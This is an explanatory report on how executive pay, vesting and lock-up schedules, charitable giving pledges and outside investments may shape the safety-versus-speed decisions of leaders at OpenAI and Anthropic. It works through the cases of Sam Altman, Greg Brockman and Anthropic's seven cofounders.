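# Small equity stakes, giving pledges and non-financial motives among the leaders of frontier AI labs

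## Why leaders' pay was expected to shape safety decisions

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders decide how long to test a model before release, how much computing power safety researchers get, and whether to hold back a product while a rival sells a similar one. Many of these decisions are safety trade-offs, meaning that the company has to give up revenue, speed or competitive position to lower risk. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes a model of the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) built by Bueno de Mesquita, a dean at the University of Chicago, and coauthors. The central tension in the model is that a company cannot spend the same resources on both moving faster and making its systems safer.

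Research on executive pay offers one explanation of how leaders settle such trade-offs. Most of a typical chief executive's financial incentive comes from shares in the company. A fast release can lift the share price within weeks, and a leader who can sell soon afterwards keeps the gain. Some harms take years to appear, such as a weakness that attackers learn to exploit only once thousands of businesses are running the model. By then the leader may have sold the shares, left the job, or both. Safety work requires spending and delays releases now, while the accidents it prevents would happen later, probably under a different leader. A leader motivated by financial gain will therefore cut safety work.

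Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a version of this argument about catastrophic technologies in general. Managers hold their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so a company struggles to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, however large. Trout also finds a similar mismatch in frontier AI between short-term competitive pressure and long-term safety. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and the paper recommends compulsory insurance, which would turn distant costs into higher premiums now. The point about short tenure applies better to hired managers than to founders who still run their labs.

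The forum post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that lab staff who judge how dangerous a model is should not receive shares whose value depends on the answer. One reader wondered whether the labs had enough cash to do this. Another replied that a company doing well can always raise it by selling more shares to investors.

### Vesting, lock-up and the pay horizon

Equity means ownership of a company, in the form of shares or options to buy shares at a set price. A leader who receives equity as pay usually cannot sell it at once. The shares must first vest, meaning the leader earns full ownership of them by staying for a set time, often several years. If the company then lists on a stock exchange, insiders also may not sell during a period after the listing called the lock-up. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US investor-education page *Initial public offerings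 lockup agreements*. Vesting and the lock-up together set the leader's pay horizon, which is how far ahead their pay leads them to look.

A hypothetical case shows why the time horizon matters. A leader owns 1% of a company worth $100 billion, a stake of $1 billion. Releasing a new model now, without six more months of testing, would add $10 billion to the company's value within weeks. It would also create a 50% chance of a serious failure four years later that destroys $30 billion, an average loss of $15 billion. The early release would therefore reduce the company's value by $5 billion on average, and a 1% owner who held their shares throughout would lose an average of $50 million.

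Suppose that all the leader's shares have vested and the lock-up ends in 180 days. The leader sells everything that day, collects 1% of the $10 billion gain, or $100 million, and owns nothing when the failure happens. If the same 1% stake vested only in year five, the leader would face the $50 million loss and would do the testing.

The leader need not be able to sell everything. If they can sell a fraction *s* of the stake before the failure, their average gain from releasing early, in millions of dollars, is

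100*s* − 50(1 − *s*) = 150*s* − 50,

which is positive once *s* passes one third. On these numbers a lock on half the stake would not be enough to change the decision.

The argument assumes that buyers don't foresee the failure and that the failure reduces the company's own value. If buyers did foresee it, the company's market value would fall by $5 billion on news of the release, and the leader would lose money even by selling early. The argument is therefore strongest when leaders know more about a model's risks than investors do. If the damage falls on strangers who are never compensated, rather than on the company, the leader with five-year vesting has no more financial reason to test than the leader with 180 days. The same is true if the failure kills everyone, since no shareholding would then matter.

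Lock-ups can expire in stages rather than on a single date. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out its schedule. Current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. The lock-up then releases up to 303 million more on December 15, another 303 million on January 5, and 353 million on each of two further dates in January and February. Another 1.7 billion become available shortly after the annual results, and later batches follow each earnings report. A schedule like this gives insiders a reason to want a high share price on many dates, several of them just after the company reports its results.

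A lock-up also doesn't stop insiders from selling in the offering itself. Each of Anthropic's seven cofounders sold 3,378,378 shares in its offering at $83 a share, for about $280 million apiece, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each cofounder held about 240 million shares before the sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), so each sold roughly 1.4% of their holding.

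*Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, is the best-known test of whether executives act differently when they can soon sell their shares. They point out that earlier studies measured how strongly a chief executive's wealth moved with the share price, whereas in theories of short-termism the harm comes from the incentive's horizon rather than its size. They instead measured how much equity was about to vest. Boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the company's current investment opportunities are unlikely to explain them.

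*Equity Vesting and Investment* (2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the equity vesting in a quarter was associated with an annualised 0.2% decline in the growth of research and capital spending, scaled by total assets. This decline equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies issued more positive earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts, roughly as one would expect if executives were preparing to sell shares.

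The result supports the pay-horizon argument but does not prove it for AI. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, concedes that the cancelled investments might have been bad ones, in which case executives close to a vesting date were right to cut them. Long-run share returns cannot easily show which explanation is correct, because many other decisions also affect them. Research spending also differs from safety work, although both pay off late. Much of an AI lab's research and capital spending goes into building the next model faster, and investors may reward that spending straight away. A lab leader near a selling date could therefore cut safety testing and raise investment in the same quarter.

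### Exposure per $1,000

The horizon describes when a leader's wealth depends on the company, and exposure per $1,000 measures how much. This exposure is the change in the leader's wealth when the company's value changes by $1,000. For someone who simply owns shares, it is the fraction of the company they own multiplied by 1,000, so the 1% owner above has an exposure of $10.

The classic estimate, from *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990), is that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The estimate covers large listed US companies from 1974 to 1986 and counts pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. A large part of the incentive came from share ownership, although most chief executives held only a very small fraction of their company's shares.

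Jensen and Murphy thought this far too little, and concluded that US companies paid their chief executives like bureaucrats. They worried that an executive with so small a stake has little reason to care what happens to the owners' money, which is nearly the opposite of the AI safety worry. Both worries can be right, since a leader can have a small stake, a short horizon, or both. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck later warned about short-term thinking, arguing that managers destroy value when they steer earnings to meet analysts' forecasts.

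Later research found that chief executives' exposure rose as companies handed out more options, then fell again. Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, found that measures of the link between pay and performance had grown by factors of 2 to nearly 7 between 1980 and 1994. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) report in their survey, *Executive Compensation*, that the median chief executive in the S&P 500 index of large US companies had an effective stake of 0.37% in 1992, 0.74% in 2002 and 0.34% in 2014. Those stakes equal $3.70, $7.40 and $3.40 per $1,000, so the 2014 figure was almost back to the 1990 estimate.

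Hall and Liebman proposed the other revision, which was to measure the dollars an executive gains when the company's value rises by 1%. They objected that a tiny percentage of a huge company is still a lot of money. By 2014 the median S&P 500 chief executive effectively held $67 million of equity, so a 1% rise was worth about $670,000 to them.

The survey by Edmans and colleagues reconciles the two measures by distinguishing between two kinds of decision. The percentage stake matters for decisions that cost the same number of dollars whatever the company's size, such as buying an unnecessary corporate jet. The dollar value of the stake matters for decisions that change the company's value by some percentage, such as a restructuring, because their effect in dollars grows with the company's size.

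Hiring another team of testers costs a fixed sum, which barely affects the wealth of a leader with a small percentage stake, but delaying a flagship model while a rival ships could reduce the value of the whole company by some percentage. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% fall would erase about $11 billion. Even an executive whose wealth changed by Jensen and Murphy's $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth would lose about $36 million. If pay does shape safety decisions, its effect should be clearer in release dates than in safety budgets.

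### Money, votes and what else a leader gets

A share normally carries both economic rights, which are a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if the company or the share is sold, and voting rights, which are a say over directors and major decisions. Companies can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares, describes one class of stock, held mainly by business partners, that has full economic rights and almost no votes. A single share of another class, held by a company that the cofounders own, has 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no economic rights.

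Exposure per $1,000 measures only financial interest, but a person who runs a company without any financial interest in it still gains from running it. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a person gains from running a company and does not share with the other owners, such as influence, status or the power to choose its direction. Perks are the simplest case because they have a dollar value. Edmans and colleagues calculate that at the 2014 median stake, an executive who takes $1 million of perks from the company loses only $3,400 on their own shares.

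The same calculation applies to non-financial benefits. A leader who owns a fraction *a* of the company bears *aL* of the loss when a decision destroys value *L*. If that is the leader's only loss and the decision is worth *B* to them personally, they will go ahead whenever *B* is greater than *aL*. As *a* shrinks, a smaller personal benefit is enough, and when *a* is zero, any benefit is enough. That benefit could be the satisfaction of holding back a dangerous model or the glory of launching first. Taking away a leader's shares therefore removes one reason to hurry and one reason to listen to the owners, so the leader's decisions then depend on their other motives.

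### Leaders who do not fit

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct equity in the company, and Anthropic's cofounders have each pledged to give away 80% of theirs. If pay alone determined leaders' decisions, one would expect these leaders to take more time over safety than leaders who stand to keep all their equity.

Lab leaders also have unusual room to act on non-financial motives. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed individuals overrule those investors on how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. Standard pay theory assumes that owners give managers shares so that they will act in the owners' interests, but the investors in these companies have accepted less control over managers than the theory assumes.

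There are four other competing explanations for these leaders' decisions. One is that they want control over a technology they expect to reshape the world, and care about shares mostly for the votes. Another is that they want a place in history, and so want to be remembered as first or as responsible. A third is that they believe in the mission and sincerely think the world will be better off if their company leads. The last is that their motives hardly matter, because investors, staff and rivals would push anyone in the job towards much the same choices.

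Pay remains a possible explanation for leaders' safety decisions despite small equity stakes and giving pledges. A leader without direct equity in the lab may own stakes in other companies, some of which do business with it. A founder who gives away 80% still keeps 20%. The colleagues whose support a leader needs may not have pledged to give anything away, and may be waiting for their lock-ups to end so they can sell shares.

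## Sam Altman: no direct stake in OpenAI, large stakes elsewhere

Altman was already rich when OpenAI became valuable. He sold Loopt, a social network, in 2012, and from 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives new companies money and advice in return for a small stake. He also invested heavily himself. By 2024 he had holdings in more than 400 companies, worth over $2.8 billion, according to *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024). He cofounded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and took no shares when it later set up a for-profit arm.

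### From "enough money" to regret

In June 2023, when OpenAI was worth about $27 billion, Altman told a Bloomberg technology conference that he didn't need a stake because he had "enough money", but that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). He listed having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and having an interesting life, which are all private benefits of control.

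Altman originally chose not to hold equity in OpenAI because he sat on its nonprofit board, which wanted a majority of its members to be independent of the company. He said in 2023 that he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never again have to explain why he had none.

Altman had a very small indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund connected with Y Combinator, which he called "immaterial" in 2023. *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson later put it at less than a fraction of a percent and said it had already been sold. But in October 2026 Altman spoke of a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, so the sale may have covered only part of it. At the $852 billion valuation that Newsday gave in May 2026, even 0.01% of OpenAI would be worth $85 million.

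Altman came closest to a large stake in September 2024, when OpenAI was planning to restructure. Bloomberg reported that the company was considering granting him 7%, worth about $10 billion at the $150 billion valuation then being discussed. Altman told staff that there were no current plans for a "giant equity stake" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said that directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision.

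At the same staff meeting, Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that investors were concerned about his lack of equity. Standard pay theory predicts this concern. With a 7% grant, Altman would have gained or lost $70 for every $1,000 change in OpenAI's value, about twenty times as much as the median S&P 500 chief executive in 2014 for the same change in their company's value.

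When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it said that Altman would not receive a stake in the new company (Sophia, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*, Reuters). No outlet appears to have reported an equity grant to him since then. If OpenAI goes public, which Altman has ruled out for 2026, its prospectus will have to disclose any stake he holds.

By autumn 2026 Altman had changed his mind about the choice. In a Vanity Fair interview published on October 5, he confirmed that he held no direct equity and called this a mistake, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. Most people do not think about the world that way, he said, and going without equity had become "this big trust-destroying thing". He said that he used to be very motivated by money, and that there is no more "stuff" he wants. He wished he had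 simply taken the stock. (Asked whether he does the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true".)

Turning down billions of dollars can make people trust someone less, partly because a shareholding is an interest everyone can see and allow for. If a chief executive has no visible financial reason to work so hard, people start looking for a hidden one, and Altman's investments elsewhere gave them a possible answer. Investors also worried that he might not care enough about their returns. The interview is weak evidence about his motives, though, because Altman gave it after months of public questions about his investments, and saying that he should have taken the shares didn't commit him to anything.

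### A token salary

The salary usually quoted for Altman, $76,001, was his pay for 2023, up from $73,546 in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024). Altman has said that he receives "whatever the minimum for health insurance is". ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's tax filings, divides the 2023 figure into $64,957 of pay from related organisations and $11,044 of other compensation. In 2024 his pay from related organisations was $65,638, but his other compensation rose to $48,036, for a total of $113,674. Several of OpenAI's outside directors received more than Altman that year, at $140,000 each.

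Chief executives of listed companies sometimes go further and take a salary of one dollar. Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang (2011), in *The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary*, found that executives who did this tended to be wealthy and influential, and that equity-based pay made up for the salary they gave up. They concluded that the gesture was opportunism presented as sacrifice. It can also be read more favourably, because an executive who swaps salary for shares takes on more of the owners' risk, which is what Jensen and Murphy wanted. On either reading, the dollar salary is little guide to how much the executive stands to gain.

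Altman doesn't fit this pattern well, because OpenAI has given him no shares to replace the missing salary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, fits it much better. ProPublica lists $65,000 of pay for Brockman in 2023, within $50 of Altman's, but he also had an equity stake that he valued at nearly $30 billion in 2026.

### The holdings in the trial exhibit

The fullest account of Altman's outside holdings comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Altman rejected the claims. Musk cofounded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a rival lab. At the trial in Oakland, California, on May 12, 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo showed a list of Altman's investments in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their values at the end of 2025.

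Altman's stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Most of that, about $1.7 billion, was in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant. He also held $633 million of Stripe, which makes payments software, and $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. Together these three stakes come to about $2.6 billion. His stake in the chipmaker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. The other companies were smaller software, device and drug businesses, except for the social network Reddit. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million on the day the company listed in 2024, but he had sold them by the end of 2025.

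Forbes put Altman's fortune at about $4 billion, so well over half of it was in companies with OpenAI deals, including roughly two fifths in Helion. He first invested in Helion and became its chairman in 2015. In 2021 he put in another $375 million of his own money, according to GeekWire. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

### How a contract raises the value of a holding

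Altman confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of Helion. Dividing his stake of about $1.65 billion by the company's $5.4 billion valuation gives 30.6%, or an exposure of $306 for every $1,000 change in Helion's value. An agreement with OpenAI could raise that value as follows:

1. OpenAI agrees to buy electricity from Helion in the future. It need not pay anything yet.
2. Helion can now show investors that one of the world's largest buyers of computing power wants its product. Its future sales look larger and more certain.
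3. At the next funding round, investors pay a higher price per share. Suppose they value the existing company at $6.4 billion, up from $5.4 billion.
4. That price applies to every existing share, so Altman's stake gains about $306 million on paper. He can sell some of it or borrow against it before Helion has delivered any power.

For a company with no revenue, these expectations make up almost all of its value. Stripe already has many customers, so a single contract would change its value much less.

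In this example OpenAI loses nothing, and the contract may be good for both companies. The conflict becomes more serious if OpenAI overpays. Suppose OpenAI pays $100 million more than the power is worth, and Helion's owners gain that $100 million. Altman gains about $31 million through his stake in Helion and loses nothing through OpenAI, in which he has no direct stake. In general, a leader who owns a fraction *a* of the lab and a fraction *h* of the supplier gains (*h* − *a*)*T* when the lab overpays by *T*.

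By the same formula, giving Altman equity in OpenAI would not have solved the problem. With the 7% stake Bloomberg reported, he would have lost $7 million on his OpenAI shares and still come out about $24 million ahead overall. Overpaying Helion would cost him money only if his share of OpenAI were larger than his share of Helion.

The size of a company's contract with OpenAI is a poor guide to the size of Altman's conflict of interest. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, and The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* later put the spending at double that, with OpenAI also receiving equity in the chipmaker. If the deal had doubled the value of Cerebras, Altman would have gained $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune. Helion had not sold OpenAI any electricity, but a 1% rise in its value was worth about $16.5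 million to him, more than 200 times his 2023 pay.

None of this establishes that an OpenAI contract raised Helion's price, but on May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee cited Helion when it asked Altman for documents on how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. The committee said it wanted to be sure that charitable funds were not "artificially increasing the market value" of companies in which an executive held an interest. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to examine OpenAI's documents before any stock market listing.

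In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had done business with its officers or with companies in which they held at least 35%. That answer doesn't cover OpenAI's large contracts, which belong to the operating company. The return covers only the nonprofit, which had under $15 million in assets. Altman's stake in Helion, at roughly a third, would also fall just short of the 35% threshold on its own.

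### Recusal and board review

Altman answers the conflict-of-interest charge by saying that other people made the final decisions. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, and that he did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman answered that he had stayed out of choosing whether to go ahead and of signing off on the finished deal. He said OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the 2024 agreement only gave it the opportunity to do so later. He knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but not its details. He left Helion's board that month, and Helion said this was to let the two companies explore future partnerships.

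Altman was more closely involved in a 2024 deal with Reddit that GeekWire values at $200 million. He took part in the negotiations while owning a large stake in Reddit, which Molo called an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve any final terms.

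These safeguards help prevent the simplest kind of self-dealing, in which an executive agrees to a bad price with a company they own, but they work less well at earlier stages of a deal. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He also said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did this while chairing an energy company. A recused chief executive can still decide which problems the company treats as urgent. The staff who negotiate with Helion also work for Altman and know that he owns a third of it.

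OpenAI's interest in Helion also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Altman backed Helion years before that need was obvious. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant from 2028, which suggests that a large buyer could want the power without its chief executive owning a stake in Helion. But Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's biggest investors, so its agreement is not fully independent evidence.

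### Greg Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman is a useful comparison because he also cofounded OpenAI and helps to run it, but has a large stake in it. He testified on May 4, 2026 that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, a figure not publicly known before (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, 2026). He had put none of his own money into the company (Quartz, 2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, his stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost him about $3 billion.

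Musk's lawyers also had Brockman's private notes, which they called a diary. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), the same entry called the moment the only chance to "get out from Elon", and the judge quoted the entry in the order that sent the case to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Brockman why he had not given the bulk of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit.

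Brockman answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into building OpenAI after Musk left. He testified that his financial interests still came second to the nonprofit's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He denied that the size of his stake breached any duty to humanity, and said OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. A tax filing valued the nonprofit's interest in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

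OpenAI had already complained that Musk was quoting the notes selectively. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) includes longer passages from November 2017, in which Brockman and another cofounder, Ilya Sutskever, worry about raising billions of dollars as a nonprofit and about Musk starting a competitor. The passages support OpenAI's claim that the founders had reasons besides personal wealth for wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI's reply does not address the line about a billion dollars.

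That line is better evidence of motive than most of what lab leaders say in interviews, because Brockman did not write it for an audience. It shows that he was thinking about personal wealth while helping to decide OpenAI's structure. But it is a single question in a private notebook, and it cannot show whether he would have chosen differently without the prospect of wealth. It also concerns the company's structure, so it has no direct bearing on how he later weighed safety against speed.

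Comparing Altman and Brockman offers only a weak test of whether direct equity matters. They face the same safety trade-offs with very different exposures, so if equity decided such questions, Brockman should want to move faster than Altman. Nothing in the trial coverage points to such a split, and Newsday calls Brockman Altman's top lieutenant. But two people at one company make a very small sample, and their finances overlap. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the firm that manages his personal investments, then worth $10 million. The head of Musk's family office warned at the time that this could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he didn't know he would put it quite like that. Brockman also owns shares in Helion, and he held shares in Cerebras at times when OpenAI was discussing buying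 it.

### What going without equity changes

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, so he does not have the incentive that the pay-horizon argument describes, which is to launch early and then sell shares. He would also lose nothing on OpenAI shares if an accident destroyed most of the company's value.

His outside holdings replace little of this exposure. Suppose a serious failure halved OpenAI's value, wiping out $426 billion, and Helion lost 10% because investors expected AI companies to buy less power. Altman would lose about $165 million on Helion, or 39 cents for every $1,000 that OpenAI lost, compared with $35 for Brockman. Altman's indirect exposure is tiny by Jensen and Murphy's measure, but the loss would be about 4% of his fortune, which few people would ignore.

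These incentives also differ in timing. Helion's value depends on whether fusion works and on how much electricity AI companies will want in the 2030s. Delaying one model by six months would hardly change either. A long industry-wide slowdown might, so the holding gives Altman some financial reason to oppose broad limits on AI growth but very little to rush a particular release. His conflict of interest over Helion mainly concerns how OpenAI spends its money.

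The possibility of a future grant of OpenAI stock could matter more than any of Altman's current holdings. If he thought he had a one-in-ten chance of someday receiving 7% of the company, his expected gain would be $7 for every $1,000 added to its value, about twice that of the median S&P 500 chief executive in 2014. This assumes that the board would grant a fixed percentage. If it granted a fixed dollar amount instead, he would gain nothing from raising OpenAI's valuation beforehand, because a higher valuation would shrink his percentage. OpenAI's statement in 2025 makes a grant look unlikely, but the board has discussed one before, investors wanted it, and Altman now says he should have taken the stock.

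## Anthropic's cofounders: the 80% pledge and the votes they keep

Anthropic's seven cofounders took equity in their company, as Altman now wishes he had done, and each has since pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Each cofounder's shares were worth more than $25 billion in early December 2026. The cofounders can revoke the pledge, and they have transferred very little of the money so far. They would also keep their majority of the general shareholder vote even if they gave the shares away.

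### What they promised

On January 26, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay about the risks of AI that all seven cofounders would donate 80% of their wealth. Fore (2026) reported the pledge the next day in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Amodei gave inequality as the reason. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it, and complained that many of them, especially in technology, had become cynical about philanthropy. Forbes estimated each cofounder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time, so the seven were promising roughly $21 billion.

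In October Anthropic restated the pledge in its prospectus, where a company can be liable for misleading investors. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledge in the prospectus covers "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic". The cofounders could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic also told investors the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and that the timing, amounts and recipients were undecided.

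The change from "wealth" to "equity in Anthropic" makes little difference while nearly everything the cofounders own is Anthropic stock. It could matter more as they sell shares, because the cash and anything they buy with it are part of their wealth but not equity in Anthropic.

It is also unclear which shares the 80% refers to. It could mean 80% of what a cofounder owned when the company listed, or 80% of whatever they still own when they start giving. Someone who sold half their stake and then gave away 80% of the rest would have donated only 40% of the original holding. The pledge has no deadline, so a cofounder could give nothing for twenty years without breaking it. It also has no legal force and names no recipients, so no charity could sue for the money.

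### Seven nearly equal stakes

The seven cofounders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. They left OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021. People often call Benjamin Mann a cofounder too, because he has been at the company since its founding. Anthropic does not count him as one in its prospectus because he does not belong to the Founder LLC, the company through which the seven hold their special voting share. The prospectus's statement about the 80% pledge therefore does not cover him. Mann is also missing from the ownership table, so the size of his stake is not public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

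In that table, the cofounders' holdings at the end of September 2026 range from 231.8 million shares for McCandlish to 244.2 million for Brown, and total 1.69 billion. Each cofounder's figure includes about 2.8 million options and stock units that had vested or would vest within 60 days. Such an even split is unusual for a Silicon Valley startup, where the chief executive normally owns much more than the colleague who runs a research team.

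The filing gave no total share count, so Lichtenberg worked one out. Anthropic had said that 846.8 million shares equalled 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which counts the shares that would exist if holders turned all their options and convertible notes into stock. That implies about 16.9 billion shares, of which each cofounder owned about 1.4% and the seven together about 10%.

Each cofounder's percentage depends on which shares are counted. The usual valuation of about $1.1 trillion at the time of the listing appears to cover only issued shares, and on that basis each cofounder owned about 1.8%. The fully diluted valuation was about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

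Anthropic (2026) set that price at $83 a share on November 18. The pledge was then worth:

- 1.69 billion shares × $83 = about $140 billion held by the seven cofounders
- 80% of $140 billion = about $112 billion pledged
- the remaining 20% = about $28 billion, or $4 billion for each cofounder

The company also sold about 1.1 billion new shares in the offering, including the extra shares that Anthropic (2026) said the banks had bought by the time the offering closed. The new shares diluted each cofounder's stake to about 1.3%. If their pledged shares still count as their own, each cofounder gains or loses about $13 for every $1,000 change in the company's value, nearly four times as much as the median S&P 500 chief executive did in 2014.

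The share price has since fallen to $73.85 on November 25 and rebounded to close at $121.04 on December 3, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The cofounders held about 1.66 billion shares after their sales in the offering, so the 80% they pledged was worth about $98 billion at the low and $161 billion six trading days later.

Each cofounder's stake is a small percentage of Anthropic, but at the December 3 price it was worth about $29 billion, close to the nearly $30 billion that Brockman said his OpenAI stake was worth. A cofounder who gave away the full 80% would still have about $5.7 billion, more than Altman's entire fortune.

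### What has already changed hands

Dario Amodei has made the clearest gift so far. The ownership table lists him with 245 million shares, but about 4.6 million of those are in donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts to which donors give assets permanently while still advising on where the money goes. Amodei no longer owns the shares in these funds, but he still votes them under proxy agreements. They make up roughly 2% of his listed holding and were worth about $560 million on December 3.

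Even this gift may not have reached a working charity, because donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. The other cofounders may have given shares too, but the table covers only shares that a person can vote or sell, so it would exclude any they had donated outright.

We can't infer much from how little the cofounders have given so far, because Anthropic's shares had no public market until November 2026 and most charities have little use for stock they cannot sell. Still, Amodei's gift shows that a cofounder could give shares before the listing.

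The cofounders also sold about $280 million of shares each in the offering. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, which is $250 million divided by $74, the midpoint of the price range that Anthropic first offered to investors, so they seem to have decided to sell $250 million each and calculated the number of shares from that. The final offer price was above the range, which Novaknown calculates brought each of them about $30 million more. Existing stockholders sold 23,648,646 shares in total, exactly the sum of the seven cofounders' sales, so no other insider sold in the offering.

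In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) suggested that the founders had seen "the writing on the wall", though he conceded that nobody could determine their motives. The timing is weak evidence for his suggestion. Anthropic had disclosed the planned sale before trading began, and each cofounder kept more than 98% of their shares. If they had waited until December 3, each would have received about $129 million more for the same shares. According to Novaknown, neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei had reported any other sale by November 26.

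The cofounders now face the longest lock-up of any Anthropic insiders. It lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of November 18, 2026, about twice the usual period, but ends earlier if the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results before then. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

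Each cofounder may sell up to 29% of their holding sooner, from around May 2027, after the first-quarter results. That is about 69 million shares, worth $8.3 billion at the December 3 price. The pledge lets them keep only 20%, so a cofounder could sell everything they mean to keep at the first opportunity and then hold only shares they have promised to charity.

### Gifts from the company and its staff

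The cofounders' pledge is separate from two other giving schemes at Anthropic. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. That figure covers a company fund, shares pledged by staff, and the company's match for the staff pledges, but not the cofounders' 80%.

The largest part is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026. Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares into it, worth about $102 billion on December 3. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Anthropic has published no timetable for giving them away, but has promised more details about how it will govern the fund.

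The fund could also grow, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline was the $83 offer price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50 a share. On December 4 the stock rose another 4.1%, according to 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), a machine-written market report. That implies a close of about $126, which would meet the first threshold if a single day's price is enough.

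About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

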